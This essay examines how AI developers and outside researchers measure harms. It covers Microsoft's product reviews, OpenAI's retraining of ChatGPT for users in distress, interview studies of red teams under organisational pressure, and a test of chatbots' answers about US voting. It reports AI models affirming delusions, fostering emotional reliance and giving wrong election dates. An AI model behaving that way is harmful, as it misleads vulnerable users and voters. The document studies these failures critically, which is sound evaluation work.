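Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. To handle that many, the company asks employees a few factual questions about each product and uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. It also holds a "Sensitive Use" review when a product could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft counted more than 450 of these cases in the same twelve months, and over 30% involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy.

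These totals show that many products go through the process, but not what the process changes. They could be the same if reviewers had approved every product on the first day, because Microsoft doesn't report how many products its reviewers sent back, delayed or refused. It also doesn't report how often a harm occurred before and after a mitigation.

The case studies have more detail but hardly any results. The team behind the Copilot Cowork agent tested whether attackers could manipulate it and whether it stuck to its task. Microsoft says the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say higher than what. The team behind Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions, and over 250 clinicians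 helped to evaluate it. Microsoft didn't publish how often the service asked about missing details before and after the change.

Microsoft says more about benefits. It reports that its human resources staff handled 20% more cases with Copilot's help. It also says that the team running a customer service agent on its website halts deployment if safety and accuracy test results fall below a set standard. That is a real release criterion, but Microsoft doesn't give the standard or say whether the team has ever halted a deployment.

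The amount of testing developers do doesn't show whether their products have become safer. Microsoft's central red team did about one and a half times as much testing as the year before. If it found more failures, that could be because the products had become worse or because the testers had looked harder.

### OpenAI and users in distress

OpenAI has published more about harms related to psychological distress among ChatGPT's users. It had no measure of this distress in early 2025, but by October it had a five-step process. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the steps. The company defined the kinds of harm, began to measure them, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, changed the model and the product, and measured again. This process is close to Microsoft's sequence but adds a sensible check of the definitions before changing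 the model and product.

The company wrote detailed guides for three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The guides describe the signs to look for in a conversation and distinguish good replies from bad ones.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people, though the groups overlap.

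OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a lot. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about one message in 10,000. At that rate, wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the other messages would roughly double the estimate. OpenAI doesn't give its detector's error rates in the post.

On October 3, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model. It had trained the new version to recognise distress, avoid affirming delusions and guide people towards professional help. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It then measured the results in three ways:

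| Area | Fall in poor replies in real conversations (estimate) | Fall in poor replies on difficult cases, as rated by clinicians | Replies that met the guidelines in an automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

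The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The other two columns compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's headline claim is a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fall short, based on real conversations, but the company doesn't give the starting rate. A 65% reduction would leave 7% of replies falling short if the starting rate was 20%, or 0.7% if it was 2%. OpenAI also made several changes at around the same time, so it isn't clear how much the retraining contributed.

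The clinicians found a smaller improvement, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% cut would leave about 26% of GPT-4o's poor replies (0.75 × 0.35), a total reduction of roughly 74%, but the clinicians found 39%. These figures come from different conversations and perhaps different standards, so they needn't agree, and progress may be slower on difficult cases. Still, the 39% to 52% range is probably the better guide to what mental health professionals would think of the change.

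The failure rate on the automated test fell most for psychosis and mania, from 73% to 8%. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned what OpenAI considers a good reply, which helps users only if OpenAI is right.

Two clinicians judging whether a reply was good agreed 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Two people who each approved half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and if each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). OpenAI's post doesn't include the share of replies that the clinicians approved, so readers can't tell how far their agreement exceeded chance. OpenAI also doesn't say there whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. The clinicians belonged to a network that OpenAI had built, and some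 members of the network had written ideal replies for the project.

City AM's *ChatGPT* called the update "an illusion of care" and objected that vulnerable people were still at risk among hundreds of millions of weekly users. "Illusion" seems too strong, since all three measurements point to an improvement, but the objection about scale is fair. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and 1% of them get a poor reply, that is 12,000 people a week. OpenAI measured replies, not what happened to users afterwards, so these figures don't show how many people the update helped.

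The exercise led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. The company had already listed long conversations as a weakness. It then built a set of difficult ones and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them. Later, it added "safety summaries" so that ChatGPT could take earlier warning signs into account. A test that scores each conversation separately would miss a danger that emerges only over several conversations.

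### Pressure on red teams

Practice can be much less orderly elsewhere. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Some worked for technology companies, others for outside contractors, universities or government projects. The researchers recruited them through social networks and personal referrals, then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

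Red teaming often came late. In eleven cases it began after the developers had built the software, and in four it came just before release. Serious flaws are expensive to fix by then, because the fix may mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another tester's team found that it could pause the sensors supplying a weather prediction system. The defenders could not repair the flaw, and the company's furious leaders ordered the team to stop attacking.

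Some firms aimed only to avoid trouble with regulators. An engineer at an online shopping company said her firm tried to be the second least compliant in its industry. She reasoned that regulators would go after the worst offender, while the safest company would have to give its customers a worse experience.

Other testers worked from lists of forbidden words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different set of keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond those words. Counting forbidden words is a form of measurement that takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but like the imagined "hibiscus" test, it can miss most of the harm.

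Ren and colleagues also found that red teams often had little power inside their organisations. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. In another case, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Testers who worked closely with developers, and so knew how they had trained the model, tended to look for the weaknesses that the developers already expected.

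In one of the better examples, a company building an AI system for psychological therapy arranged for a human counsellor to step in when someone testing it showed signs of serious distress.

Seventeen interviews can show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red teaming experience, and blue teams were barely represented. Keyword lists may also be more common in China, where some came from government agencies. Feffer and colleagues had already warned, in a 2024 survey that Ren and colleagues cite, that a lack of clear guidelines and reporting standards was undermining red teaming.

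### Why teams don't use published tests

Teams that want to measure a harm may not be able to use the many published tests. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to check language model systems for problems such as stereotyping and demeaning content. Half of them worked for big technology companies. All 12 had run into obstacles that kept them from using public tests, and no more than two of them used the same one.

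Practitioners most often complained that the tests didn't fit their products. One needed workplace scenarios, but the published tests covered casual chat. Another examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Half the practitioners were uncomfortable using any public dataset, because a model might do well on a test just by having trained on the test data.

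Even a suitable test could be hard to adopt. Some practitioners couldn't send customers' data to an outside tool or get permission to use a dataset. One practitioner's company preferred a short list of perhaps 30 cases that a product must always pass, and the practitioner didn't know how to reduce a large benchmark to that. Others had no time to search for tests, so they wrote their own. Those tests may suit the product better, but outsiders usually can't inspect them.

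Five of the 12 practitioners said they often gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to mitigate it. They first asked whether a fix was available, whereas teams following Microsoft's scheme measure a harm before looking for a fix.

Measuring a harm can be useful even when a team can't repair the model, because the team can still delay the product, restrict its use or warn people. It may also need a number to persuade its managers to pay for research into a fix. If teams measure only the harms they can already fix, the hardest ones could remain unfixed because nobody has shown how common they are. Skipping the measurement makes some sense if no result would change what the team does.

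Harvey and colleagues warn against generalising from their interviews. They emailed 73 potential participants they didn't know and got one interview. People who had struggled with published tests were probably more willing to talk. Many of the research team had also measured these harms for companies and run into some of the same problems. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, so practitioners may have better tools now.

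### Measurement from outside

Outsiders can sometimes measure a harm when a company hasn't published its own results. In June 2026 researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, tested how well six AI models answered questions about voting in the coming US midterm elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). They consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states. They added five questions per state that contained false or misleading claims, and asked everything in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

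They used official sources to write a complete reference answer to each ordinary question. A language model then compared the chatbots' answers with the reference answers and noted possible errors, and seven analysts made the final judgements.

In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. More than half of these were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Only 12% of all the answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. A company could therefore fairly report a failure rate of 12% and a critic 29%, depending on whether they count incomplete answers as failures.

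The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The drop was from 89% to 82% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 64% to 40% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer that tested only in English would have missed this drop. All six models did much better with false claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time in English.

The ranking of the models is less certain. In English, GPT-5.5 came first and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 84%, but each answered only 150 ordinary questions. The gap between them was eight answers, which could easily be chance. The researchers asked each question only once. They also chose states with recent rule changes or legal disputes, where errors were more likely, so the results don't show how often voters across the country get bad answers.

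The results also depend on the test conditions. The researchers reached five of the models through developer interfaces with web search turned on, while voters use apps and websites that may have extra instructions and safeguards. They questioned Meta's chatbot by hand because Meta offered no comparable interface, and they warn against comparing its results directly with the others.

In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic said it wanted Claude to accurately answer questions about when, where and how to vote. Two months later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave accurate and complete answers to 64% of the test's English questions. The test used the developer interface, so it would have missed any safeguards that Anthropic had put only in its consumer app. But businesses build their own products through that interface, so failures there matter too.

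OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT in a way that the same test couldn't detect. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by October 20 ChatGPT was using voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Because this feature is built into ChatGPT itself, researchers would have to repeat their questions in the app to test it, ideally with the feature on and off. OpenAI doesn't give an error rate from before or after the change.

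An outside test can also lead to a fix. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, studied chatbots' answers about elections in three rounds in 2023 and 2024. Its *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* says this work substantially improved the safeguards in Microsoft's Copilot against election misinformation in German, but that lack of access to data greatly restricted its work on other chatbots. Outsiders can fill in a missing measurement only when a company lets them ask its chatbot enough questions, and usually only the company can measure how often real users get a bad answer.

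### Does the measurement stage itself reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing teams that measured a harm before fixing it with similar teams that fixed it without measuring it first. OpenAI's figures show an improvement after a process that included measurement, but retraining the model on the experts' advice might have achieved as much without the initial measurements. Moonshot compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without a mitigation, which can show the effect of the mitigation but not of measuring the harm first.

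Comparing existing products wouldn't show whether the measurement stage reduces harm, because two effects could make a useful stage look harmful. Companies measure most carefully where they expect the most harm, so their best-tested products may also have the most incidents. Careful measurement also uncovers failures that a less careful team would miss.

A company the size of Microsoft could run a randomized trial to test whether measuring a minor harm before fixing it works better than fixing it at once. When red teamers found such a harm in a new feature, the company would randomly assign the feature's team to one approach or the other. Some months later, testers who didn't know which group each feature was in would run the same new tests on all of them. Suppose the problem remained in 20% of the features fixed at once and 10% of those measured first. To have an 80% chance of detecting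 that difference, the company would need about 200 features in each group, or 400 of the nearly 2,500 it reviews in a year. It should also record how long each team took and how many harmless requests each feature refused. If measuring first halved the remaining failures but delayed every release by three months, it might not be worthwhile for a minor harm.
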